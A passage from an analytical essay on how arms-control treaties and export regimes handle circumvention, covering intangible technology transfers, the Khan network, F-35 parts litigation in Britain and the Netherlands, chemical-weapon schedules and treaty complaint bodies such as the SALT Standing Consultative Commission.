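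The surest solution would be to amend Article 21 to address each kind of help by name. The article could protect anyone who helps an operation without knowing that it will involve cluster munitions, and forbid any request for the weapons, whoever controls the choice of munitions. It could also forbid depots for the weapons and any transit a government knows about, since the government has time to refuse both. Britain might object to losing some freedom, but it has already accepted similar limits for landmines.

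## Designs, data and know-how

Missile designs are harder for governments to see than ammunition depots or transit flights, because a design can leave a country as an email attachment or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs. The Council of the EU's *Export Controls on Transfers of Software and Technology by Intangible Means* (2005) notes that such transfers involve no border controls and no carriers crossing a frontier. In its typical cases, technicians send data by email, fax or a company network, and researchers share know-how abroad through scientific exchanges.

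Bromley, Brockmann and Maletta point out in *Controls on intangible transfers of technology and additive manufacturing* that many controlled goods are far less useful to an owner who lacks the related software, data or help. A treaty that deals only with goods, on the grounds that it can't stop knowledge from spreading, therefore leaves out part of what makes the goods dangerous.

### Four kinds of help without a shipment

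In the launcher example, A could help C in four ways without shipping anything.

A state could send documents, such as blueprints and manuals. These are the easiest to regulate, because a court can compare a drawing with the weapon it describes. The ABM Treaty's Agreed Statement G covered blueprints, as did the transfer ban the Soviet Union proposed for SALT II in 1975.

A could also send software and data, such as a simulation program or the results of test flights. Unlike a launcher, a program stays with A after A gives it to C, and C can copy it for anyone else. A limit on numbers therefore doesn't restrict these transfers, and nobody can reliably undo an unlawful one. The same is true of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model.

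Training and advice leave much less evidence, often only travel records and the memories of the people in the room.

Finally, A could run C's calculations as a remote service, keeping the simulation program on its own computers and sending back the answers. C never receives the program, so A can claim that it has transferred nothing. But A can end the service at any time, whereas it can't take back a file it has already sent.

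### The biological and chemical weapons treaties

Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention bans the transfer of the agents, toxins, weapons, equipment and means of delivery that Article I prohibits, but it doesn't mention information. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the transfer of chemical weapons, which it defines as toxic chemicals, munitions and specially designed equipment. That definition doesn't include designs or recipes. Under both treaties, a complaint about the transfer of a blueprint has to rely on the ban on assistance.

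The assistance ban covers all four kinds of help, since neither treaty limits the form help may take. Its drawback is that most biological and chemical knowledge has peaceful uses, so a government accused of helping will say it was teaching medicine or farming. The treaties also encourage such teaching. In Article X of the Biological Weapons Convention, the parties promise to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information for peaceful purposes, and Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention is similar. Whether a lecture fulfils a duty under one article or breaches another could therefore depend on what the speaker knew about the audience.

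The two treaties differ more on private persons. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to ban people and companies on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the party to do. Its criminal law must also cover its citizens who do these things abroad. If a chemist emails a recipe for nerve gas to a militia, his government must have a law under which it can prosecute him.

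Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires a party to prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition and retention of biological weapons on its territory, but does not mention transfer or assistance. A biologist who sends a foreign militia the recipe for such a weapon might therefore break no law at home, unless the government has passed laws that go beyond the article's wording.

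### The supplier groups' rules

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) have written more detailed rules. The MTCR covers missiles, drones and other unmanned delivery systems. Members of each group agree on lists of sensitive items, and exporters need a licence from their own government to send a listed item abroad.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) define technology as "specific information" that someone needs to develop, produce or use a listed item. It can be technical data, such as blueprints, formulae and manuals, or technical assistance, such as training, working knowledge and consulting. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) has almost the same definitions and adds algorithms and tables to its examples of data. The word "specific" excludes general education, so a university can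 teach a foreign student nuclear physics without a licence but may need one to teach her how to build a particular listed machine.

| What passes | Biological and chemical weapons treaties | NSG and MTCR |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Unlawful if sending them assists with a weapon | Need a licence if they are specific to a listed item |
| Software and data | The same | Need a licence if made for a listed item; the MTCR exempts mass-market programs |
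| Training and advice | The same | Need a licence as "technical assistance" |
| Remote services | The same | No separate rule in the definitions; advice counts as assistance, but use of a program on the supplier's computer might not |

Both groups also try to let a customer use a machine without learning how to make one. Under the MTCR's rules, a licence for an item also covers the minimum technology the buyer needs to install, run, maintain and repair it. It also covers the minimum software needed for safe operation, but not the source code, which a programmer could read and modify.

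The NSG sets stricter rules for uranium enrichment, which can produce either reactor fuel or the material for a bomb. For established enrichment methods, suppliers should avoid passing on design and manufacturing technology as far as practicable, and should try to sell plants on terms that prevent the buyer from replicating them. A buyer that uses what it received to build equipment of the same type needs the original supplier's consent to transfer that equipment to another country. Partners in a joint enrichment company may share the technology among themselves.

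Remote services fit these rules poorly because the rules were written for things that move from one country to another. The World Nuclear Association's *Adapting export controls on nuclear technology and information transfer* (2019) proposed that regulators of electronic transfers focus less on where information goes and more on who can see it and what it is. According to the UK government's *Exporting military or dual-use technology* (2021), British controls apply to transfers to a person or destination overseas and mostly ignore nationality, whereas American law also treats showing controlled data to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

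The groups' rules do not bind their members in international law. In the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the NSG says that its 48 participating governments apply the guidelines through their own laws and decide on licences separately. The NSG and the MTCR control technology only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". Read literally, that phrase lets a government with no law on emailed designs do nothing about them, although the NSG guidelines also say that suppliers should have the necessary laws.

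### Public information and basic research

Neither group controls technology that is "in the public domain" or that belongs to "basic scientific research". Information is in the public domain if someone has made it available without restricting its further spread, even if it is under copyright. Basic scientific research is work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles, without a specific practical aim.

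The exemption for public information exists largely because a licence cannot stop a buyer from reading what is already in a library. It also spares governments from licensing textbooks and conference talks. The exemption for research protects scientists, who routinely publish and collaborate across borders, and it helps governments keep their treaty promises to share peaceful knowledge. Without the exemptions, states outside the groups would have a stronger complaint. The NSG acknowledges that some of them already suspect it of trying to deprive them of nuclear technology.

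Both exemptions have weaknesses. If someone unlawfully posts a secret design online, it becomes public, and everyone else may then be free to pass it on without a licence. A drafter could limit this by exempting only lawfully published information, but prosecutors would still struggle to punish people for sharing what is already on the internet. The research exemption depends on the purpose of the work, and one experiment can serve several purposes. European Union law has carried both exemptions into its list of controlled dual-use goods, which have civil and military uses, so the meaning of basic research became a question for courts.

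### Ron Fouchier's flu paper

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced at a conference in Malta that his team had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. The US National Institutes of Health had commissioned the research, and he planned to publish it in the American journal *Science*. According to slides from UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, the American debate that followed surprised the Dutch government, which saw an export licence for the manuscript as the only instrument it had.

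Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* explains that European rules required export controls on applied research in the life sciences but not on fundamental research, so the government could require a licence only by treating the ferret experiments as applied. Fouchier faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he published without a licence. He applied for one under protest, and other scientists complained of censorship.

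The government granted the licence on 27 April 2012. The junior minister's letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), cites the favourable advice of an American biosecurity board. An earlier letter in the same file called scientific freedom a pillar of civilisation, but warned that open communication could also spread knowledge to people who would misuse it.

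Export licensing is poorly suited to journal articles. A licence normally lets a government check who will receive an item and what they promise to do with it. Anyone can read a published article, so the Dutch government could not ask readers for assurances. It could only allow publication, refuse it or ask for cuts.

Erasmus challenged the permit requirement in court, and on 20 September 2013 the district court in Haarlem sided with the government. Dutch News' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reported that the judges held that publication without a permit would have broken European rules against spreading biological weapons. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reported that similar Dutch studies would also need permits.

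The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015. Arms Control Law dates the decision to 15 July and the UNODA slides date it to 22 June, but their accounts broadly agree. The court held that the lower court should not have decided the case, because Fouchier had already applied for and received a licence. It did not find that the work was basic research. The 2013 ruling therefore no longer stands, and no higher court has ruled on the question in this case.

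The case shows that a licence rule with criminal penalties can make even an unwilling scientist wait for permission. It is much weaker evidence that such rules stop dangerous knowledge from spreading, since the paper was eventually published. A scientist who feared a refusal might also post the results online before asking, which would leave the government little to control.

### The Khan network

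The most damaging known leak of nuclear know-how also began in the Netherlands. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked there in the early 1970s for a contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco. He took home knowledge of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and later led Pakistan's enrichment programme. A Dutch court convicted him in 1983 of trying to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because the authorities had not served the summons properly.

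From the late 1980s, Khan and a network of businessmen in several countries sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. Libya also received design documents for a nuclear weapon. The network came to light in 2003, after inspectors found centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. According to *Appendix 11A*, by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the affair made governments see private actors as suppliers of sensitive technology as well as possible buyers.

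The existing rules did little to stop Khan. Pakistan had not joined the NPT and did not belong to the NSG, so neither the treaty nor the guidelines restricted its exports. Even if it had joined the treaty as a non-nuclear party, Pakistan could have pointed to the gap in Article II. Some of Khan's partners worked in NSG countries, where export laws applied, but the authorities there did not stop the network for more than a decade.

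The affair also suggests that knowledge is hard to use without goods. Libya had designs and large numbers of parts, but it had no working enrichment plant when it gave up the programme in December 2003. Investigators exposed the network by seizing a cargo, whereas customs officers cannot intercept drawings that pass between two offices. This favours controls on goods as the first line of defence, but controls on designs are still useful, because without the Dutch designs the network would have had much less to sell.

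### Resolution 1540

Khan confessed publicly in February 2004, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April. According to the Fourth Freedom Forum's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation and the United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540*, the resolution was motivated by his black market and the attacks of 11 September 2001, and was perhaps the most far-reaching change in multilateral policy against nuclear proliferation since the NPT.

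Chatham House, a London research institute, explains that the resolution binds states that never agreed to it because the Council declared the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace. That declaration allowed the Council to set binding rules under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. The resolution bound India, Israel and Pakistan, which was then a Council member and voted for it.

The resolution imposes three main duties:

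- States must not support non-state actors that try to make, acquire, move or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery.
- They must pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things or to help with them.
- They must set up domestic controls against the spread of the weapons, including controls on exports and on "related materials", a term that covers technology as well as goods.

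The third duty was the most important for a case like Khan's. The first two cover only non-state actors, which the resolution defines as people acting without a state's lawful authority. They would not have covered Khan if Pakistan's government had approved his sales, as some have suspected. The third applies to the spread of the weapons generally, so Pakistan would still have had to control the exports. Pakistan pardoned Khan in February 2004, and in September, five months after the vote, it passed an export control law that covered technology.

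Resolution 1540 lets each government decide which controls are "appropriate". Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, traces the text from a broader plan against proliferation to a narrower code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept. The compromise gave every state a duty to control technology, but set no common list of what to control and no penalty for weak laws. The resolution covers only technology already covered by treaties, supplier groups or national lists, so its effect depends partly on lists that states outside those treaties and groups had no part in writing.

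### Lists and the duty to enforce them

Supporters of lists and licences argue that they are easier to apply than a treaty's general ban on assistance. A company can check whether its drawing belongs to a listed machine, but it can't easily tell whether sending the drawing would "assist" a weapons programme. The groups can also revise their lists without parliaments having to ratify an amendment. The NSG agreed 54 changes after a three-year review that ended in 2013, and in July 2025 it endorsed revised advice on intangible transfers. The NSG also says that few NPT parties have been refused listed items, and that nearly all refusals have concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. If so, the controls have had little effect on ordinary trade.

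Licensing laws also give prosecutors rules to enforce. In 2009 an American judge sentenced J. Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, to four years in prison for giving two foreign graduate students access to restricted data from his work on drones for the US Air Force. In February 2023 the American company 3D Systems agreed to pay a $20 million penalty to settle a State Department case over unlicensed exports. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the company had transferred sensitive aerospace data to its own subsidiary in China. A treaty ban on transfers to "other States" might well not have covered either case, because the recipients were students and a subsidiary.

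SIPRI's *Intangible Transfers of Technology and Software* (2024) examined violations and near-violations involving missile technology and sorted the violations by type. It described controlling intangible transfers as a known challenge that has become more pressing because of the growth of private space companies. Known cases help officials recognise similar ones, but they can't show how often the controls work, because the number of unnoticed violations could be small or very large.

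Supporters of a binding duty point out that most governments do not take part in the NSG, and that a supplier like Khan can work from a country outside it. SIPRI's *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* describes every known case of a state diverting peaceful nuclear supplies to a military programme as an export control failure. Supporters of a duty see these failures as a reason to require controls everywhere. Supporters of control lists can answer that many of the suppliers had export laws, and that better lists and more inspectors would have helped more than another promise.

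The second answer seems right for countries that already have working licensing offices. The lack of a treaty duty was not why the Netherlands lost its centrifuge designs. But that answer does not help with a state that has no export law. In that case, a binding duty gives other governments grounds to complain, which voluntary guidelines do not. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly avoids the choice, because it both lists chemicals and requires every party to make the treaty's bans part of its criminal law.

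Weapons programmes that inspectors have examined closely, such as those of Libya and Iraq, could provide better evidence. For each important design or period of training, an investigator could ask which country it came from, whether that country's law covered the transfer, and whether anyone tried to enforce it. If most of the help came from countries without a law, that would support a binding duty. If it came from countries whose control lists omitted the item, the lists need revising. If the law covered the transfer but nobody acted, the money should go to enforcement.

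Governments could also estimate how many transfers they miss by auditing the email and server records of a random sample of companies that handle listed technology. Comparing the results in countries that passed laws soon after 2004 with those that passed them later would give a rough measure of what Resolution 1540 achieved. Companies would resist such audits, which would also miss conversations and transfers by people who know how to hide them.

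## Parts, middlemen and trade with non-parties

Customs officers can stop a shipment of aircraft parts more easily than an email, but only if someone knows where the parts will end up. A part may pass through several factories and warehouses before anyone fits it to a weapon. The main agreement on such trade is the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT), which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013. The ATT doesn't ban any weapons, but its parties promise to control their exports of eight categories of conventional arms, from tanks and combat aircraft to rifles, and to refuse some of those exports, whether or not the buyer's state has joined.

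### What the Arms Trade Treaty requires

Article 4 of the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) extends the treaty's export rules to parts and components, but only "in a form that provides the capability to assemble" one of the listed weapons. The ABM Treaty named the components it covered, whereas the ATT leaves each exporter to decide what qualifies. On a narrow reading, Article 4 covers only a complete kit, so several exporters could evade it by each sending a different section of a fighter aircraft. On a wider reading, it covers any part that contributes to building the aircraft. British and Dutch law largely avoid the question by requiring a licence for military goods in general, including parts.

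Article 6 of the Arms Trade Treaty bans some transfers outright. A party may not authorise a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or the party's other treaty obligations. It also may not authorise a transfer if it has "knowledge at the time of authorization" that the items would be used to commit genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes.

Article 7 covers exports that Article 6 doesn't forbid. The exporting state must assess whether the items would "contribute to or undermine peace and security", and whether someone could use them to commit or facilitate a serious violation of the laws of war. It must consider ways to reduce these dangers, and must refuse the export if an "overriding risk" remains. The treaty doesn't define "overriding". If the exporter learns something new after granting a licence, Article 7 only encourages it to reassess.

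Article 11 deals with diversion, which ordinarily means that weapons reach a user or a use that the exporter never approved. The exporter must assess this risk, and the article suggests measures such as examining the middlemen or asking for certificates about the final user. But Article 11 refers only to the eight categories of complete weapons, not to the parts in Article 4. If a broker buys fighter engines with a forged certificate, only the Article 7 assessment requires the exporter to foresee it.

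### The British exception for F-35 parts

The best test of these rules so far concerns the F-35, a stealth fighter that eight partner nations build together. According to the High Court judgment in *The King (on the application of Al-Haq)* (Males and Steyn, 2025), Britain is the largest supplier after the United States and the only source of many critical parts. It sends parts to assembly lines in the United States, Italy and Japan, and to a Global Spares Pool that keeps existing aircraft flying. Israel is not a partner, but as a customer it orders new aircraft and draws spares from the pool.

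On 2 September 2024 the British government suspended licences for equipment that Israel might use in Gaza. It had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with the laws of war, and that there was a clear risk of serious violations. But it kept licensing F-35 parts unless it could identify them as going to Israel. The Defence Secretary had advised that Britain could not cut off Israel without disrupting the whole F-35 programme, and that even a brief disruption would seriously harm international security.

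Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception, arguing that Article 6 applies when a state should have known of the risk of war crimes, even if it did not know they would happen. The government replied that the article requires actual knowledge that the items "would", not might, be used for war crimes. The wording supports the government's reading, but that reading makes the prohibition very hard to apply to parts. An official would have to know that a particular ejection seat was going into an aircraft whose crew would commit a war crime. A government could avoid knowing this by sending its parts to a shared warehouse.

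The two sides also disagreed about Article 7. Al-Haq argued that a state must refuse an export that would more likely than not lead to serious violations. The government read the article as allowing it to weigh that danger against the benefits of the export. It argued that stopping the exports would immediately harm international security, while misuse of the parts was uncertain and Israel did not depend on F-35s to continue the war.

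The reference to arms that "contribute to" peace supports some weighing of benefits against harms. But the exporter must refuse when there is an overriding risk of "any" of the listed harms, and the only thing the article tells it to consider alongside that risk is how to reduce it. The government's argument also depends on treating the export as support for the whole F-35 fleet. If the export is only the share of parts that reaches Israel, the benefit to NATO largely no longer counts.

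The High Court refused Al-Haq permission to bring the case on 30 June 2025. It held that the government, not the courts, should decide whether Britain stayed in a defence programme that ministers considered vital. Parliament had not made the ATT part of domestic law. The government's published export criteria refer to the treaty, but the judges found that the minister had made the exception outside them. They added that if a court could review the question at all, it should ask only whether the government's reading of international law was "tenable", and they found that it was.

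The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November 2025, according to its press summary, *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025). Two of the three main grounds failed because the minister had not claimed to apply the export criteria. Neither the Court of Appeal nor the lower court decided which side had read the Arms Trade Treaty correctly, so the rulings show how little British courts will do to enforce the treaty but are weak evidence of what it means.

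### The Dutch warehouse

One of three regional warehouses for F-35 parts is at Woensdrecht in the Netherlands. The United States owns the parts, but they need a Dutch export licence to leave the country. In 2016 the government granted a permanent general licence that covered deliveries to Israel and other countries. After the war in Gaza began, the minister responsible for trade reviewed the licence and let the deliveries continue. Three Dutch organisations, Oxfam Novib, PAX and The Rights Forum, went to court.

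A Dutch court first rejected a claim seeking to stop deliveries of F-35 parts to Israel. On 12 February 2024, the Court of Appeal in The Hague found a clear risk that Israel would use the parts in serious violations of international humanitarian law, and gave the government seven days to stop the deliveries. The government said it would obey but would appeal to the Supreme Court, because it considered foreign policy a matter for the State (Government of the Netherlands, *State lodges appeal in cassation against judgment on distribution of F-35 parts*, 2024). It then removed Israel from the licence's permitted destinations.

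Castanet's *Dutch high court orders government to reevaluate license* reports that government lawyers argued a ban would have no practical effect because the United States would deliver the parts anyway. They may be right, but every supplier in a large programme could make the same argument. The International Court of Justice rejected a similar one in a 2007 case about the duty to prevent genocide. It held that a state can't excuse itself by showing that its own efforts would have failed, since the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. The ATT doesn't contain this rule, but the reasoning suits a treaty on goods that many states could export.

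In a summary dated 3 October, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2025) said that the Court of Appeal should not have judged the risk itself, and ordered the minister to review the licence again within six weeks. When circumstances change, a minister may reassess an existing licence but does not have to. If he does, he must apply the ATT and the European Union's export rules, and must stop the exports if he finds a clear risk of serious violations. The "clear risk" test comes from the European rules and is easier to meet than the ATT's "overriding risk" test.

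In a letter to parliament on 6 October, published in the Tweede Kamer papers, the Dutch government accepted that it could not consider wider foreign-policy interests in the reassessment. Britain had also found a clear risk, but had let the value of the F-35 programme outweigh it. The Dutch rule is stricter once a review begins, but it gives a cautious minister a reason never to begin one. A general licence with no end date makes it easier to avoid a review, because the government never has to renew the licence.

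The government kept Israel excluded. Hours after the ruling it said that resuming exports would be "unreasonable" in the circumstances, according to TRT World's *Netherlands keeps F-35 parts ban on Israel despite court ruling*. It formally reassessed the exclusion a month after a ceasefire in Gaza, as reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2025), a series of papers on arms export policy. It thought a month too short to judge whether the ceasefire would last, so it kept the exclusion and promised another review within six months. The Government of the Netherlands' *Verslag Raad Buitenlandse Zaken Handel van 22 mei 2026* (2026) records that this review, in mid-May, had the same result. The next is due by mid-November 2026. The government has declined to publish its assessments, partly because they contain information that could damage its relations with other states.

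### Why only some of the parts could be traced

The Dutch ban covered parts shipped to Israel from the warehouse at Woensdrecht. It did not cover parts that Dutch companies made and sent to the United States, which might later reach Israel in a finished aircraft or as spares. The government explained the difference in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2024). Orders filled from the warehouse named the destination. When a Dutch factory shipped a part to an American one, nobody yet knew which country would receive the aircraft, and it might not be known for several years. Dutch officials therefore treated the United States as the recipient when assessing these exports, as they had long done for parts sent to manufacturers in allied countries.

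Under that method, the allied factory legally counts as a part's final destination. This is convenient for joint weapons programmes, since a company could hardly join them if it had to name the final user of every part. But it also means that a part can lawfully reach a buyer to whom the exporting state would refuse to sell directly. Sandra Dobbe, a member of parliament, objected that the government called such deliveries unlikely but could not rule them out, and demanded a firm guarantee.

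The government's answer suggests that the parts were at least partly traceable. The government thought it unlikely that Dutch-made parts had gone into Israeli aircraft since the February ruling, based on confidential data about the programme's supply chain. So the partners had some records of where parts went, but they had agreed not to share them with outsiders, which meant that a court or a parliament could not check the claim.

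The British case was similar. Al-Haq proposed that Britain tell the operators of the spares pool not to give British-made parts to Israel, arguing that the operators know which state made each part and which state will receive it. Keith Bethell, the senior defence official who gave evidence for the government, said in his open statement that the programme's rules required all the partners to agree to any such change, and that the US government owned the spares. He did not rely there on any lack of information about the parts. A security-cleared lawyer, appointed to argue against the government in the closed part of the hearing, accepted that Britain could not make the change alone.

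Britain had therefore lost control of its parts mainly through the agreement it signed, not because the parts were untraceable. Article 11 of the ATT would not help, because Israel was an approved customer and received the parts through the ordinary channel. A treaty could address this by forbidding its parties to join a shared supply pool unless each kept the right to exclude a recipient. The partners could have built that right into the F-35 programme at the start far more easily than they could add it now. Some Dutch companies are the only makers of certain parts, and the government warned that a complete halt would stop production of all F-35s and leave about 1,000 aircraft without new spares.

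### Chemicals and the states outside the convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, relies much less on predicting what a buyer will do. It sorts dangerous chemicals and their ingredients into three lists, called schedules, and restricts trade in them with non-parties:

- **Schedule 1** includes sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. A party may transfer them only to another party, for purposes such as medical research, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third state.
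- **Schedule 2** includes thiodiglycol, which goes into inks and dyes but is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Since 29 April 2000 parties may neither sell these chemicals to non-parties nor buy them from non-parties.
- **Schedule 3** includes phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that the plastics industry uses in large amounts. A party may sell these to a non-party, but only with a certificate from the buyer's government.

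Suppose a company in a party state wants to sell phosgene to a factory in a non-party. The company's government must first obtain a certificate stating that the chemical will be used only for lawful purposes and that nobody will transfer it again. The certificate also gives the quantity, the intended use, and the name and address of the final user. If the sale goes ahead, the exporting state includes it in the yearly totals it declares to the treaty's inspectorate in The Hague. If the factory wants thiodiglycol instead, the government must refuse, even if the buyer is honest.

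The Chemical Weapons Convention closes a route that middlemen used in the 1980s. The Dutch trader Frans van Anraat bought thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and shipped more than a thousand tonnes of it to Iraq, which made it into mustard gas. A Dutch court convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. No party to the convention could now approve such a sale to a non-party. Selling first to a trader in another member country would not help, because that trader's government would be under the same ban. The middleman would have to smuggle the chemical, lie about it, or find a producer outside the convention.

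Chemicals are harder to trace than aircraft parts. An ejection seat carries a serial number, but once thiodiglycol from two factories is in the same tank, nobody can tell which factory made it. The rule for Schedule 2 still works because customs officers only need to know what is in the shipment and whether the destination has joined the convention. The rule for Schedule 3 depends on assurances from a government that has not joined, and the exporter has no treaty right to inspect the buyer's factory. The three schedules also leave out chemicals with very common uses, such as sodium fluoride, which is an ingredient of toothpaste but can also help to make sarin.

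The restrictions also give states a reason to join. A state outside the convention loses both suppliers and customers for Schedule 2 chemicals, and it can regain them by joining and accepting inspections. This helped to persuade the United States, whose chemical industry warned that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out, though American officials also had other reasons to join. The Senate approved the convention five days before it entered into force. By 2025 the convention had 193 parties. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had still not joined, and at least some of them evidently cared less about the lost trade than about their security.

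If the Arms Trade Treaty had banned trade with non-parties, Britain and the Netherlands could not have sent F-35 parts to the United States, which signed the treaty but never ratified it. Neither Britain nor the Netherlands would have accepted this. Such a ban is useful only if the main producers join the treaty, as they did for chemicals and would need to do for AI chips.

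## Who decides that a treaty has been circumvented

British and Dutch judges left ministers much of the judgement about exporting F-35 parts. When one government accuses another of evading a treaty, there is often no court to hear the complaint, so it goes to whatever body the treaty provides. Some therefore think the wording of an evasion clause matters less than the body that applies it. A precise clause may achieve little if nobody can make the accused government answer questions about it, and a vague clause may be enough if the government has to answer them.

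### Five ways to hear a complaint

| Treaty | Who hears a complaint | What a decision needs |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty and SALT agreements | Standing Consultative Commission | Agreement between the two governments, in private |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | Joint Consultative Group | No objection from any party |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Executive Council of 41 parties | A two-thirds vote on matters of substance |
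| Biological Weapons Convention | UN Security Council | Nine of 15 votes and no veto |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No complaint body | Not applicable |

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the accused government the least power to obstruct. A party that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection on the other's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. But no party asked for one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments feared a retaliatory request or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The parties have been more willing to act on reports from the permanent inspectorate. In April 2021 they suspended some of Syria's rights after investigators held its air force responsible for chemical attacks.

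Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a party can complain to the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. In October 2022 Russia complained about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine and asked for an investigation. Only China voted with Russia, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. Most governments seem to have found the evidence unconvincing, but a permanent member could also veto an investigation into a well-founded complaint against it.

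The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no body that decides whether a party has circumvented it. The IAEA can report a breach of safeguards to the Security Council, but it has no authority to rule on whether NATO's nuclear sharing transfers control of a weapon. Governments can raise that question at the review conferences, where any party can block a conclusion.

### How the Commission handled a complaint

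The United States and the Soviet Union set up the Standing Consultative Commission in December 1972. Each sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers to Geneva at least twice a year. The Commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner until 1976, and his successor, Robert Buchheim, explained the process at a closed Senate hearing on 25 September 1979. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains the declassified transcript and a State Department summary of every complaint by either side.

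A complaint began with intelligence reports, such as those about the SA-5 radar at the Soviet ABM test range. A group of officials from several agencies compared the evidence with the treaty's text and considered whether a complaint would tell Moscow too much about how the United States had obtained the evidence. Buchheim said that officials tried to avoid trivial complaints and that every complaint had to relate to the terms of an agreement, but that they had no other fixed criteria. The group sent its recommendation to the president, who decided whether to complain.

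The commissioner then raised the matter under instructions from Washington, usually after giving his counterpart notice. The United States made its first complaints at a special session it had requested in early 1975. To discuss the most sensitive questions, the two commissioners met with only their deputies and secretaries present and exchanged formal statements. Graybeal believed that his counterpart sent these statements to the highest level in Moscow.

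The Soviet side replied to the SA-5 complaint that it had tested no air-defence radar "in an ABM mode" and that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for safety or measurement at test ranges. The United States had said in April 1972 that it would exempt those uses. Graybeal told the senators that the American statement "may have hurt us". But soon after the complaint, American intelligence saw the radar activity stop. The United States kept watching, and in 1978 the two governments agreed on a definition of testing.

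The Commission never ruled on whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, and could not have done so without Soviet consent. The United States got the activity stopped anyway. Privacy probably helped, because Soviet officials could change course without a public admission. The Soviet side cared about privacy and complained when American newspapers wrote about alleged violations before the 1975 session, and again in 1978 when Washington published a paper on compliance. But privacy also kept the public from judging whether the government had settled a complaint well. Graybeal said the privacy rule did not stop either government from publishing results.

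### What the Commission could and could not settle

The Commission worked best when both sides could count the same things. Under procedures agreed in 1974, the Soviet Union had to finish dismantling an old land-based launcher within four months of the day the submarine carrying its replacement began sea trials. In early 1976 it fell behind on 41 launchers and admitted this before the United States complained. It agreed to start no more sea trials with replacement launchers until it had caught up. Graybeal considered this the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, and it breached the procedures, not the limits themselves.

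The Commission also had some success with a vague rule against "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification. The United States complained in 1977 about a large net over a missile silo at a Soviet test range. The Soviet side denied that the rule applied, but later removed the net. The Soviet Union complained about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman missile silos during construction. The shelters used from 1973 covered about 2,700 square feet each. The United States insisted that they were only for protection from the weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in May 1979.

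Graybeal concluded from such cases that a treaty should have clear, agreed definitions of what it limits, but general rules on conduct such as concealment. He thought that exact limits on conduct could invite the other side to design around them, and that a general rule left more room to challenge whatever that side did next. This advice assumes that the other side will respond to a challenge, as each government did here.

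The Commission failed to settle a complaint about the size of a missile. The 1972 Interim Agreement forbade converting silos for "light" missiles into silos for "heavy" ones but did not define a heavy missile. After the Soviet side rejected its proposed definition, the United States declared on its own that it would count any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light one as heavy. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) reports that the Soviet Union then replaced its SS-11 missile, which had a volume of 69 cubic metres, with the SS-19, which had about 100. The United States complained in early 1975. The two governments soon moved the subject to the SALT II negotiations, which set the boundary so that the SS-19 counted as light.

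The Soviet Union kept deploying the SS-19, so Buchheim was too generous when he told the committee that in every case the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had removed American concerns. But even the Heritage Foundation, a critic of the SALT agreements, accepted that the new missiles went against only the spirit of the 1972 agreement as Americans defined it, not its letter. Graybeal told the senators that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention and that only the letter counted in Moscow. The Commission could help the parties apply a rule, but it couldn't impose a definition that one of them had refused to sign.

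### The dispute over Soviet tanks in 1990 and 1991

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in Paris on 19 November 1990, limited the tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. It explicitly instructed its Joint Consultative Group to address "compliance with or possible circumvention of the provisions of this Treaty", according to the text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993).

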